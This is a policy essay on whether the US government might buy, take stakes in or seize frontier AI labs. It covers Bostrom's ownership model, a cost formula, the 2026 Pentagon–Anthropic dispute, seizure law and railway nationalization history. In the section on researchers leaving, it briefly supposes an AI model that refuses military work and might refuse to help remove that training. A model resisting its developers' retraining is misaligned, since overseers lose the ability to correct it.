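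Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the US should take over both labs and make them public agencies if investors decide that frontier models can't make money for long. They doubt the models can, because each one loses its value within months, the best models are much alike, and free competitors are only a few months behind. Research would go to something like the national laboratories, with oversight from Congress. The computing side would become a utility with local or regional owners and regulated prices. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers could accept civil-service pay or leave.

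The plan is conditional, and a lab that investors value at more than a trillion dollars is far from meeting the condition. The plan also doesn't depend on the government already owning a stake. Two months earlier, the same writers had argued that taxes and a publicly built model would serve the public better than shares in the labs. They share Thierer's premise that AI should not be left to the market, but they were lukewarm about the stakes that he treats as the soft form of nationalization.

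Their takeover would not produce an AGI project either. They call the goal of replacing people with AGI fanciful and anti-social, and they want the new agencies to make AI useful instead. If the government followed their plan exactly, it would nationalize two of the leading AGI companies and stop both from trying to build AGI.

### When a stake is enough

A government that mainly wants money can get a lot from a small stake. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) quotes a CNBC calculation that 5 per cent of OpenAI would be worth about $42.6 billion, based on the $852 billion valuation from its March funding round. CNBC described the offer of a stake as an attempt to defuse political pressure. Kalash thinks such a gift could leave the companies better off if it spares them punitive regulation or a forced break-up. Trump seems inclined to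 take such a deal, since Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributes his interest to "a dealmaker's eye for profit".

A small holding can also bring influence. R Street's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* argues that even minority ownership becomes a powerful control mechanism once it comes with political influence over business decisions. In 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion to temporarily raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15 to almost 20 per cent. The extra votes let it defeat a resolution that would have kept one vote per share, so France got double votes on its long-held shares. The Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

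R Street cites these cases as a warning against small stakes, but they are also evidence that a government with a small stake may not need a takeover. France won its vote with less than a fifth of Renault's shares, and Washington kept the steel plant open without buying the company. In both cases, though, the government was blocking something. A veto might let officials stop a lab from releasing a model, but it would not let them choose the next training run or move the researchers to a secure site. A stake is therefore a better substitute for a takeover when the government wants to stop a lab from doing something than when it wants to build AGI itself.

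A minority stake could also discourage a takeover, because the government's shares would lose value if the threat of one drove researchers out. Much of a lab's value depends on a few hundred people who can resign, and Schneier and Sanders accept that some would leave if their pay fell to civil-service levels.

### Bostrom's case for investor ownership

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes using share ownership to prevent nationalization. One or more companies would develop AGI under government rules, and people anywhere could buy shares in them. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country.

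Politicians and wealthy people who held shares would lose money in a seizure, so they would have a personal reason to oppose it. Multinational companies use the same tactic in countries with weak courts by bringing in prominent local families as co-investors. Bostrom would also place data centres in several countries, so that a government that seized the company would not get all of it. He also suggests remote switches that would let a large enough group of countries shut down the American data centres.

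Bostrom prefers an open company to a national project for several reasons. Anyone with savings could buy shares in the company, whereas a US project would leave out the 95.8 per cent of people who live outside the US. Property law is old and well tested, and private investors would supply the money. Rival powers might race a little less hard against the leading company if they could buy into it. Bostrom admits that poor countries would have very little influence per person and that China might well continue with its own projects.

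The protection against a takeover is probably weaker than Bostrom hopes. He concedes that AGI companies could be easier targets than defence contractors, because they may make enormous profits while employing few people and being blamed for job losses elsewhere. A later Congress could break a pledge not to nationalize. Spreading data centres across other countries would also make model weights harder to protect from spies, and fear of espionage is one of the main arguments for a state project.

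Most of the resistance to a takeover in this scheme would come from private and foreign shareholders, who can exist whether or not Washington owns shares. Bostrom gives state shareholders a smaller role. He suggests that people who own nothing might come to resent a hugely rich company, and that this would be less of a danger if states, sovereign wealth funds or pension funds held some of the stock. The 5 per cent proposals could have a similar effect, because millions of households receiving an AI dividend would be co-owners in practice, and many of them would dislike a takeover that ended the payments.

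A government-led project is also possible under investor ownership. In Bostrom's single-company version, the US government could hold back competitors, allow mergers that antitrust law might forbid, and form a partnership with the company. He expects each side to keep a kind of veto over the other, but a determined government could get quite close to Aschenbrenner's Project without buying out any shareholders.

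### A simple model

A short formula puts these forces on one scale. Suppose the state owns a fraction s of a lab worth V, and wants the rest. The remaining shares are worth (1−s)V. If the state pays a fraction k of their fair price, it spends k(1−s)V and gains (1−k)(1−s)V on the purchase. Adding what it gains in control and subtracting the costs gives:

Net gain from takeover = B(1−c(s)) + (1−k)(1−s)V − L − D(s)

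- B is what full control is worth to the government, beyond the market value of the shares and beyond the control it already has through laws and contracts.
- c(s) is the part of B that the stake already provides, between 0 and 1. It depends on the terms as well as the size. A golden share can have a high c with s close to zero, while a much larger stake on Intel's terms has a c close to zero.
- L is the value that the takeover destroys, for example because researchers and customers leave.
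- D(s) is the legal and political cost, such as lawsuits, a fight in Congress, and other companies' fear that they will be next.

When the state pays full compensation, k is 1 and the purchase term is zero for every s. A state that already owns half of the company has to buy only the other half, but it also gives up the money it could have sold its own shares for. That amount equals what it saves on the purchase, so the stake reduces the cash needed without changing the net price.

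The amount of cash needed can still matter politically, because Congress would have to provide it. A smaller appropriation is easier to pass, which lowers D in the model.

### A lab worth $1,750 billion

This example uses a lab worth $1,750 billion, about twice OpenAI's March valuation. Three sizes of stake, s, correspond to real cases. PYMNTS reported no talks about a stake in Anthropic, so s was zero there in July 2026. Altman's idea, which Moon reported, would make s 5 per cent, and Senator Sanders's bill would make it 50 per cent.

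The other inputs are invented for illustration. Let B be $1,000 billion, L $400 billion and D $500 billion, with full compensation. Suppose a 5 per cent stake already provides 5 per cent of the value of control, and a 50 per cent stake provides 50 per cent.

| Stake | Cash needed | Control still to gain | Net gain if D stays at $500bn | D at which the gain matches the no-stake case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
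| 0 | $1,750bn | $1,000bn | $100bn | $500bn |
| 5% | $1,662.5bn | $950bn | $50bn | $450bn |
| 50% | $875bn | $500bn | −$400bn | $0 |

If the stake changes only control, it makes a takeover less attractive. The 5 per cent stake halves the net gain, and the 50 per cent stake turns it into a large loss. To cancel this effect, the 5 per cent stake would have to reduce D by a tenth, and the 50 per cent stake would have to eliminate D, which no stake could do.

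The stake could instead raise the value that officials see in control, for example through what their directors learn. To bring the net gain back to $100 billion, this perceived value, B, would have to rise by a little over 5 per cent with the 5 per cent stake and double with the 50 per cent stake.

A stake raises the odds of a takeover only if it lowers D, or raises the perceived B, by more than it substitutes for control. On these numbers, a small passive stake could do that fairly easily because it substitutes for so little. The result for the large stake depends heavily on the guess about c. If the Sanders commission were weak and provided only a fifth of the value of control, D would have to fall only to $300 billion instead of zero. A government that had already pushed the Sanders bill through Congress and the courts might well face a D that low.

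Paying less than the fair price makes a takeover more attractive overall, but it also strengthens the case that stakes reduce the odds. At k = 0.8, the state would gain $350 billion from underpaying if it started with no shares, $332.5 billion if it started with 5 per cent, and $175 billion if it started with half. The gain shrinks because the state can underpay only for shares it doesn't already own.

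The state's loss also depends on when the company is valued. The formula assumes that the state pays the price from before anyone resigns, so it bears the whole of L. If a court instead based compensation on the company's value after the researchers had left, the state would lose nothing with no stake, $20 billion with 5 per cent and $200 billion with half, and the other owners would bear the rest. Under that rule, owning shares would give the government another reason not to scare off the researchers.

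The government is not the single careful buyer that the formula assumes. A president might ignore L if the damage would come after the next election, and might value control for reasons that have little to do with the country's interest. The size of B also matters far more than any of the adjustments for a stake, so a stake can change the decision only when it is already close. If a catastrophe or a Chinese breakthrough tripled B to $3,000 billion, the net gain at the three sizes would be $2,100 billion, $1,950 billion and $600 billion, even with D unchanged.

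## Can a government control AI labs without owning shares?

A government that can get what it wants from a lab through laws and contracts has less reason to buy or seize it. In 2026 the US government threatened to compel Anthropic to work for it, tried to cut the company off from military suppliers and forced two of its models off the market, without owning any of its shares. Like a minority stake, these powers are better for blocking a lab's actions than for making it build something, as a government-led AGI project would require.

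### What a state-run project would need

A state-run project would need chips, the weights of the best existing models, researchers, money and legal authority. A minority stake in a lab supplies very little of this.

| Need | Minority stake in a lab | Majority stake in a lab | Powers that need no shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | No claim on them | Use of the lab's own chips and cloud contracts | Priority orders under the Defense Production Act |
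| Model weights | No right to a copy | Control through the board | Contracts to use a model, export controls to stop its transfer |
| Researchers | No hold on them | Power to hire and fire, but not to prevent resignations | Federal jobs, limits on foreign staff |
| Money | Dividends, or the proceeds of a sale | The lab's revenue | Spending approved by Congress |
| Legal authority over other labs | None | None | Existing laws or new ones |

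A small stake would help the government a little with funding. Five per cent of a company worth $1.75 trillion is $87.5 billion, but the government would have to sell the shares to spend that money, and Aschenbrenner's Project would cost trillions. Majority ownership matters more because a majority owner can appoint directors who order a particular training run, and the company could hardly challenge its own board's instructions in court.

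### Soft nationalization

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, two AI governance researchers, predicted in 2024 that the US government would turn to soft nationalization. They reasoned that American companies lead in frontier AI and that advanced AI will affect the balance of military power. Washington has prioritized technological superiority for decades, so they expected it to want more control over the labs as models improve. They listed 13 sets of tools for gaining that control. One is buying shares, and others include overseeing a lab's daily work and limiting its customers, published research and use of compute.

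They thought full nationalization unlikely for practical reasons. It would break with a long American habit of leaving innovation to private competitors. Some labs are also tightly integrated into much larger companies, and Nvidia alone was worth $3 trillion at the time. In their most extreme scenario, set in 2035, the government does take over a biotech start-up whose AI method makes it easy to design bioweapons, but it does so to end the company's research.

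These obstacles look smaller if officials become convinced that superintelligence is near, because a government that frightened could change the law and borrow the money. Cheng and Katzke answer that officials would probably take three to five years to become so worried, and would try softer tools along the way. If those tools worked, officials would have less reason to go further. This argument is reasonable, but it fails if AI improves too fast to give them that long.

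The Cairo Review describes a similar path in stages. Officials first get visibility through reporting rules, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. They then get a say over some training runs, deployments and releases of model weights through conditional permission. In the third stage, operational integration, the labs develop classified models in secure facilities and the government directs some of their computing capacity. Seizure becomes a serious option only after a crisis or if these measures fail to satisfy the government.

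The essay names four events that could push Washington to integrate or seize AI labs: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Two of these had partly happened by mid-2026 without leading to a seizure. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from general release, and the National Security Agency was reportedly using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, with Anthropic engineers working inside the agency.

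### The Pentagon's ultimatum

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. That language conflicted with Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. According to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to get the software without the company's consent.

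Rozenshtein points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the two threats are difficult to reconcile. If Anthropic's software was a danger to the military, it is hard to see why the government should force the company to supply it.

Agencies routinely use the act to get priority for things a company already sells, including software. The act also lets the president require a company to accept a contract. In addition, the president can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. Governments used this broader power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic, but courts have barely tested it.

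Much depends on whether the government wants an existing product or a new one. The act does not clearly let the government demand a product that a company doesn't make, and the regulations normally allow companies to refuse such orders. The Pentagon could argue that Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits is the same model on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service, and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government on this point.

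The Pentagon would have a weaker case for ordering Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its safety training, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The order might also violate the First Amendment if courts treat training decisions as expression. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which a magistrate judge in New York rejected in one case. But the FBI relied on a law that gave it much less power to compel work than the Defense Production Act would.

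The same distinction would apply to an AGI project. The government could probably require Nvidia to fill a federal order before anyone else's, since Nvidia already sells the chips. Requiring a lab to train a model more powerful than any that exists would be much harder to defend. The act is therefore a better way to get compute than to direct research.

Congress may also narrow it. The president must already find that a material is scarce and essential to defence. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House bill to renew the act would require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency as well. That would be a modest limit, because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves.

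Most of the act's powers are due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill that became law in September. The law firm Haynes Boone explains that the powers lapsed for some weeks in autumn 2025, when agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times, so another lapse would probably be short.

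Hegseth never tested these arguments in court. According to Lawfare, by the Friday deadline the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the act in favour of the supply-chain designation. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* reports that the Pentagon wanted to stop all its suppliers from contracting with the company.

A federal court in San Francisco suspended the designation in March, and in late August Judge Rita Lin ruled that it was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She noted that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after labelling it a risk, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic had less success in Washington, where it was fighting a separate designation under another law. At a hearing there in May, two of the three appeal judges questioned whether a court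 could second-guess Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon still classed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in early September.

After six months of pressure, the Pentagon and Anthropic were in court. But by February other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Because the labs were competing, Hegseth was able to get from others the terms he had failed to get from Anthropic by threatening it, and the government did not need to own shares in any of them.

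### The export order on Fable and Mythos

The executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up the voluntary early-access scheme, rejected any licensing system for frontier models. Ten days later the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence for two of its models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted transfers of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models with an "is informed" letter, which can impose an export-licence requirement on a single company without a general rule. Anthropic would need a licence before transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm calls the use of export controls on AI models and on access to them unprecedented. Anthropic responded by disabling access to both models, as Just Security explains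 in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and the models returned the next day. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Anthropic and the government worked together before the decision.

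The letter gave officials more power over Anthropic than the government's Intel shares give it over Intel. It took two finished models off the market, and it could have kept foreign researchers away from them for as long as it stayed in force. Restricting who can work with the models comes close to choosing some of a lab's staff, which is part of running a project. The letter did not let officials decide what Anthropic trained next. But a government that can hold up a valuable release may be able to get other things in return for allowing it, perhaps including a model trained for its own purposes.

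This also affects how freely companies enter voluntary arrangements. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access to new models. The White House accord of September was also voluntary, though the companies had seen what happened to Anthropic in June. Washington is limited in how often it can use this leverage, because foreign customers who fear another sudden withdrawal may turn to Chinese open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers.

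The events of 2026 broadly fit soft nationalization, but they did not follow the Cairo Review's order. The government imposed conditional permission before it had a settled system for visibility. One part of the security establishment was working alongside Anthropic's engineers while another called the company a risk. Some of the control was temporary, since Commerce withdrew its letter and a court struck down one of the designations. The stages look more like tools that different agencies use as needed than steps in a sequence, so today's controls are weak evidence of how close a seizure is.

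### The law of seizure

A president would need authority from Congress to seize a lab outright. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to seize them.

A statute authorized President Wilson to take over the railways in 1917, and a wartime statute authorized Truman to take over the coal mines in 1946, but no statute authorized Truman to seize the steel mills. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to settle labour disputes but decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has become the standard test of presidential power. Under that test, a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action,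 uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will.

In 1952 the Defense Production Act let the government requisition property, but the government told the court that the procedure was too slow for the crisis. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president who used the act to seize a lab today would therefore probably be near the weak end of Jackson's scale.

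The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. It covers goods that Congress has approved exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme, so it would be an awkward basis for seizing a company that sells its models to businesses and the public.

These limits bind a president acting alone. Congress could authorize a takeover with a new law, and after a catastrophe it might do so within days. The courts might also act too late to matter. Truman could return the steel mills after eight weeks, but officials who controlled a lab for that long could copy its weights. A judge could order them to delete the copies but would have trouble checking that they had.

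### What a lab would cost

Even if Congress authorized a takeover, the government would have to pay just compensation under the Takings Clause, which normally means fair market value. For Anthropic, that price more than quadrupled in nine months. Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* described it as a $380 billion company in February 2026. Investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion when it listed on the stock market in November, the Associated Press reported.

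According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for all activities under the Defense Production Act since fiscal year 2020. Buying Anthropic alone would cost more than 130 times as much. The government would get a valuable company in return, but a president couldn't fund the purchase from an existing budget.

A government that wanted an AGI project rather than a company might pay less by requisitioning a lab temporarily, because it would owe compensation for the period of use instead of the price of the whole company. This could still be expensive. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim for lost customers as well as rent. A lab requisitioned for years would also lose business customers, which could add to the compensation.

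Taking a copy of the weights could be cheaper still. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause, so the government would probably owe the lab compensation. But courts generally measure compensation by the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. If officials kept their copy secret and the lab went on selling its model, the lab's loss might be fairly small. However, a copy of the current model would not give the government the people who could build the next one.

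### Would the researchers stay?

The US government can seize a lab's computers, but the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude stops it from forcing the staff to stay. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues that coercion could leave the state in charge of a lab that has fallen behind.

In the essay's invented scenario, the Pentagon first gets access to an existing model, which competitors overtake within a quarter. It then gets the latest model, which refuses some military work. The government forces the lab to train the refusals away. The lab complies but takes twice as long as usual, and three or four important people resign within a month. Investors get scared, the lab struggles to pay for the compute it has ordered, and the government guarantees the lab's commitments in exchange for board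 seats. The state gains control through coercion, and its formal role in the company comes later as a result.

Many researchers could leave, because California does not enforce non-compete agreements and a surprising number of core researchers already have tens of millions of dollars or more. Some also chose their employer on principle, such as the senior staff who left OpenAI to found Anthropic because they disagreed about safety. Replacing such people is hard even for a rich employer. Meta hired top researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI for tens of millions of dollars each, but jhallard notes that it still had not regained a place among the top American labs.

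How much this matters depends on how much the lab slows down. The essay puts the lead of American frontier labs over Chinese ones at about seven months in early 2026. If a takeover halved a lab's speed while Chinese labs kept theirs, a seven-month lead would disappear in 14 months. If the lab lost only a fifth of its speed, the lead would last almost three years.

The scenario assumes one reluctant lab with healthy American competitors that would hire its staff. If the government merged all the leading labs, as Aschenbrenner expects, people who resigned would find it hard to do the same work elsewhere in the country. Some researchers might want to join. Many physicists worked on the atomic bomb willingly because they feared that Germany would build one first. A government that seized a lab to get around its ethical limits would probably lose far more people than one that acted after a catastrophe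 or a Chinese breakthrough.

Automated research could make it matter less if researchers left after a seizure. Most daily work at a frontier lab is software development, which better models already speed up. The Cairo Review wrote in June 2026 that AI might be less than a year from improving itself without human intervention. If models did most of the research, a lab's progress would depend mainly on its weights and chips. The state can requisition both, with compensation, so the strongest practical argument against seizure, that researchers would leave, would be much weaker.

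Automating research would not end the government's dependence on a lab's staff. Somebody would still have to decide which experiments deserve the compute and which results to trust, and jhallard describes labs where such decisions rest heavily on luck and unwritten know-how. A model trained to refuse certain military work might also refuse to help remove that training. Investors would probably value a lab with automated researchers at far more than $1.75 trillion, so by the time the government could do without the staff, it would have to pay much more for the company.

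## What happened when states took stakes in railways?

Governments have guaranteed, bought, seized and sold railways since the 1840s, so there is a long record of what happens when a state invests in an industry that many others depend on. In France and the United States, insolvency or war contributed far more to takeovers than any earlier state shareholding did. Prussia best supports the view that a little state involvement leads to more, although the state expanded its role mainly by running its own lines rather than holding shares in private ones.

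### Prussia buys out the private lines

Prussia at first left its railways to private companies. In November 1842 the king decided to use state funds to promote the lines the country urgently needed, partly by guaranteeing interest on the capital invested in them. *Bittschrift der Rheinischen Eisenbahn-Gesellschaft* (1843), a petition from a Rhineland railway company, quotes the decision. Such a guarantee exposes a government to a railway's losses without letting it run the railway. The state also took shares in some of the companies.

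From 1850 the Prussian state went further, building some lines itself, often because no investor wanted them, and buying others. It also managed several private lines on their owners' behalf. Prussia gained more state lines when it annexed new provinces in 1866, and the indemnity that France paid after the war of 1870–71 gave it money to extend them. By 1879 the state ran more kilometres of railway than the private companies did.

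That autumn the government asked parliament for the power to buy four large companies, including the Cologne–Minden railway, according to Yamada (1987), in *ドイツにおける鉄道国有化*. The Spectator expected Chancellor Otto von Bismarck to push the purchases through because he was "not the man to abandon an idea". By the end of 1884 the state owned most of the Prussian network, according to Buchner and Jopp's *Full steam ahead*, which calls the first wave of purchases the biggest financial transaction in German history until then.

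The cabinet's case for the purchases appeared in English as Railroad Gazette's *The Argument for State Railroad Ownership*. Much of it is about waste. In 1877 Prussia had 50 separate managements for about 18,000 kilometres of track. Passengers and freight had to change from one company's railway to another at 175 stations, many of which had duplicate ticket offices, depots and locomotives. About two-thirds of freight revenue came from goods that travelled on more than one railway, and the companies sometimes took a year to work out who was owed what. A private monopoly could have ended the duplication, but the cabinet thought it would be too powerful.

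The cabinet also argued that regulation had failed. The state could not change the companies' existing legal rights without paying compensation, and the companies disputed its power to make them lay second tracks or rebuild stations. The cabinet also wanted reliable lines for moving troops, and it complained that low freight rates for imports undermined customs duties. Prussia therefore had a strong reason to buy the railways. Washington lacked such a reason in 2026, when export controls were enough to take two of Anthropic's models off the market.

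The government was arguing for its own bill, and it may also have wanted the money. *Nationalizations and the Development of Transport Systems* (Bogart, 2008) cites estimates that the state railways came to supply nearly a fifth of Prussia's government revenue. Their return was 2 to 3 percentage points above the interest rate on government bonds.

The guarantees and shares of the 1840s are a weak explanation for purchases of private lines that began more than 30 years later. The state's own network explains them better, because it gave Prussia officials who knew how to run a railway, and each private line the state bought made the rest of the network more useful. The cabinet argued similarly that the "mixed system" of state and private lines contained the reasons for its own replacement. But a good deal of the state network's growth came from two wars, so military success also helps explain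 the purchases.

If the United States followed Prussia's route, the important step would be building a large state-run computing network rather than owning shares in Intel. The Genesis Mission's supercomputers are a small start on such a network.

### France takes 51 per cent

From 1858, six large companies ran most of the French railway network. Politicians discussed buying out the railway companies in 1848, after the war of 1870 and after the First World War, according to IHS CGT Cheminots (2013), a railway union's history institute. The companies had powerful political allies, and there was no parliamentary majority for ending private management until 1937.

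In the meantime the state took over weak lines. In 1878 it set up a state railway to take over ten small failing companies, and in 1908 that railway absorbed the much larger Ouest company, according to the Science Museum Group's *Chemins de Fer de l'Etat*. Successive governments also lent money to insolvent private railways. In *Ownership of Railway Stock in France and the United States, 1840-1940*, the historian Jim Cohen is sceptical that they did so to protect small investors' savings, because institutions owned blocks of shares large enough to control the companies' management.

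On 31 August 1937 the government and the companies agreed to merge the private and state lines into a national company, SNCF. It began operating on 1 January 1938 with 42,700 kilometres of line and 515,000 workers, according to the Science Museum Group's *Société Nationale des Chemins de Fer Français (SNCF)*. The state held 51 per cent of the shares and the old companies held 49 per cent, so this was nationalization in the strict sense.

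The private shareholders got a fairly gentle exit. Cohen, in *Nationalization and Private Shareholders*, explains that the state guaranteed to redeem their stock at its face value over time. The old companies kept seats on SNCF's board until 1982. France therefore took control in one step and spent about 45 years removing the private owners. It had little reason to hurry, because the first 51 per cent had already given it control. Today the state owns all of SNCF through shares that it cannot sell, according to SNCF's *Fact or fiction?*

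The railway companies' insolvency made the old arrangement hard to sustain, and the left-wing Popular Front's victory in the 1936 election made a change politically possible. The state's earlier support probably contributed too. A government that keeps lending to failing companies already covers many of their losses, so taking control adds less to its costs. R Street fears a similar rescue would follow a public stake in an AI lab, but the French state had mostly been a lender rather than a shareholder.

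In the same decade, the US federal government bought railway shares from insolvent banks and railways, but private shareholders kept the majority and continued to bear the market risk, as Cohen notes. Those purchases did not lead to a national takeover. The two countries differed in many other ways, but a minority stake in a distressed railway was not enough by itself to cause a takeover.

### American control without shares

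Twenty years before SNCF, the United States took control of its railways without buying them. The railways could not cope with wartime traffic in 1917, and goods piled up unshipped. On 26 December President Wilson announced a federal takeover, which began two days later under Treasury Secretary William McAdoo, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*. Wilson relied on a 1916 law that let the president take over transport systems in wartime.

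U.S. Congress (1918) set the terms the following March in the Federal Control Act. The government could pay each company up to its average annual operating income for the three years to June 1917, and kept any income above that amount. It had to return the property in about the same condition as when it took control. The president could set freight rates and order new track, with a $500 million fund to help pay for the work. Companies needed permission to pay more than their usual dividends.

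The act also let the president use the fund to buy the railways' shares and bonds, which the Treasury secretary would hold on the same footing as a private investor. The state could acquire a stake only after it had taken control, whereas people usually worry that with AI the stake would come first. A stake would have helped to finance the railways, but the government didn't need one to give them orders.

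The railways were a government-led project for 26 months if the test is who makes the decisions, even though their private shareholders kept their property. War caused the takeover, and earlier state ownership played no part.

### Why the Plumb Plan failed

Some people wanted to extend the arrangement or make it permanent. McAdoo asked Congress for five more years of federal control because he thought private owners were unlikely to make the large investments the railways needed, according to Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways*. Glenn Plumb, a lawyer for the railway unions, wanted the government to buy the railways outright.

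Under his plan, which Congress considered in 1919 as the Sims Bill, the government would have bought the railways at a fair value, subject to court review. A public corporation representing the government, managers and workers would have run them. The encyclopedia entry *Plumb Plan* says that the profits would have gone towards repaying the purchase bonds, cutting rates and raising wages. The Plumb Plan League's *Labor's Plan for Government Ownership and Democracy* (1919) claimed the support of two million railway employees and several farmers' organizations. The American Federation of Labor, the main national union federation, had approved the principle of government ownership.

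The plan's opponents had an easier job than its supporters because keeping the railways permanently would have required a new law, while Wilson could already give them back without waiting for the legal deadline. Under its own terms, the Federal Control Act was emergency legislation and did not prejudge who would own the railways later. Federal control had to end within 21 months of the formal exchange of peace ratifications, but that period had not begun by March 1920 because the Senate had still not ratified a peace treaty.

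Plumb's terms also drew opposition. Investors had reason to fear a low price, because he did not accept the companies' stated capital as their true value. The Harvard Crimson's *The Plumb Plan* (1919) argued that workers would set their own wages at the taxpayers' expense and that political parties would fight over railway jobs. Although this was only one article in a student newspaper, it shows why a plan so closely tied to the unions was hard to present as benefiting everyone.

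Congress could also support the railways while leaving them in private ownership. In December 1919 Wilson called for their return to private operation, and the companies regained control on 1 March 1920. The Transportation Act of 1920 guaranteed the companies' profits for six months and provided more than $530 million in federal money, according to *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*.

If the Treasury had already owned a third of the railways, Plumb would have needed less money from Congress and faced fewer private owners. This stake would not have made the wartime takeover more likely, but it could have made it easier for the government to keep the railways afterwards. Similarly, a state shareholding in an AI lab could do more to prolong emergency control than to start it.

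### Conrail

The US government eventually owned a large railway because several private ones went bankrupt. In 1973 it set up Conrail to take over Penn Central and five other failed lines, and Conrail began operating in 1976, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Longtime Suitor Makes a Rival Bid for Conrail*. The government came to own 85 per cent of the company and the employees 15 per cent. It stepped in because a large part of the country still needed freight trains, not as a step up from a small shareholding in Penn Central.

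A 1980 law gave American railways more freedom to set their own prices, and Conrail made its first profit the next year. The Reagan administration then tried to sell the government's shares in Conrail, and in February 1985 it chose Norfolk Southern, another railway, which offered $1.2 billion. The government would have forgiven $3.3 billion that Conrail owed it, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Giving Conrail a Green Light*. Norfolk Southern would have accepted "public interest" conditions, so the government planned to keep some control by contract after selling its shares.

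Opposition in Congress held up the sale, and Norfolk Southern withdrew in August 1986. Congress then authorized a public offering. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the government sold its entire 85 per cent stake in March 1987 for $1.65 billion. Holding a large majority did not commit Washington to owning the railway permanently, but the sale took more than two years after officials had picked a buyer, even though the company was profitable.

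### Military threats and political limits

Bogart's study of 35 countries and colonies between 1860 and 1912 finds that railway nationalizations were more common or more extensive in countries that had neighbours with greater military capability, civil-law legal systems, or weak limits on the executive. Millward (2010), in *Public enterprise in the modern western world*, similarly concludes that governments often used public enterprise for national defence and political unification, and that failed regulation and socialist pressure were less important.

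The military finding fits the idea that alarm about a rival drives takeovers, and Bogart does not propose earlier state shareholdings as a cause. But military need does not settle which lines a state will take. Bogart notes that France nationalized railways in the west rather than those in the east, nearer to Germany.

Political limits often delayed a takeover without preventing it. Japan's parliament rejected a nationalization bill in 1891, but a later cabinet got one through after the war with Russia. Swiss voters rejected the purchase of one railway in 1891, then approved a plan to buy five railways several years later. The Swiss government offered an average of 406 francs a share when the market price had been 445. That ratio, which is k in the formula for the net gain from a takeover, is about 0.91.

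Governments could also push a company towards a sale. Italy sharply raised taxes on the Upper Italy Railway in the three years before it bought the company in 1875, and one historian whom Bogart cites thinks the government was trying to get the company into financial trouble. The US government put similar but milder pressure on Intel when it froze the company's grants.

### What carries over to compute

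Compute resembles the railways in that many other businesses depend on it, the armed forces want it, and it takes a great deal of capital. Lewis and Offer (2021), in *Railways as Patient Capital*, explain why the need for capital tends to bring in the state. Commercial lenders want their money back within a period that depends on the interest rate. In the paper's simple version, this period is 10 years at 10 per cent interest and 50 years at 2 per cent. Projects that take longer to pay back their lenders need a guarantee, a protected market or public money.

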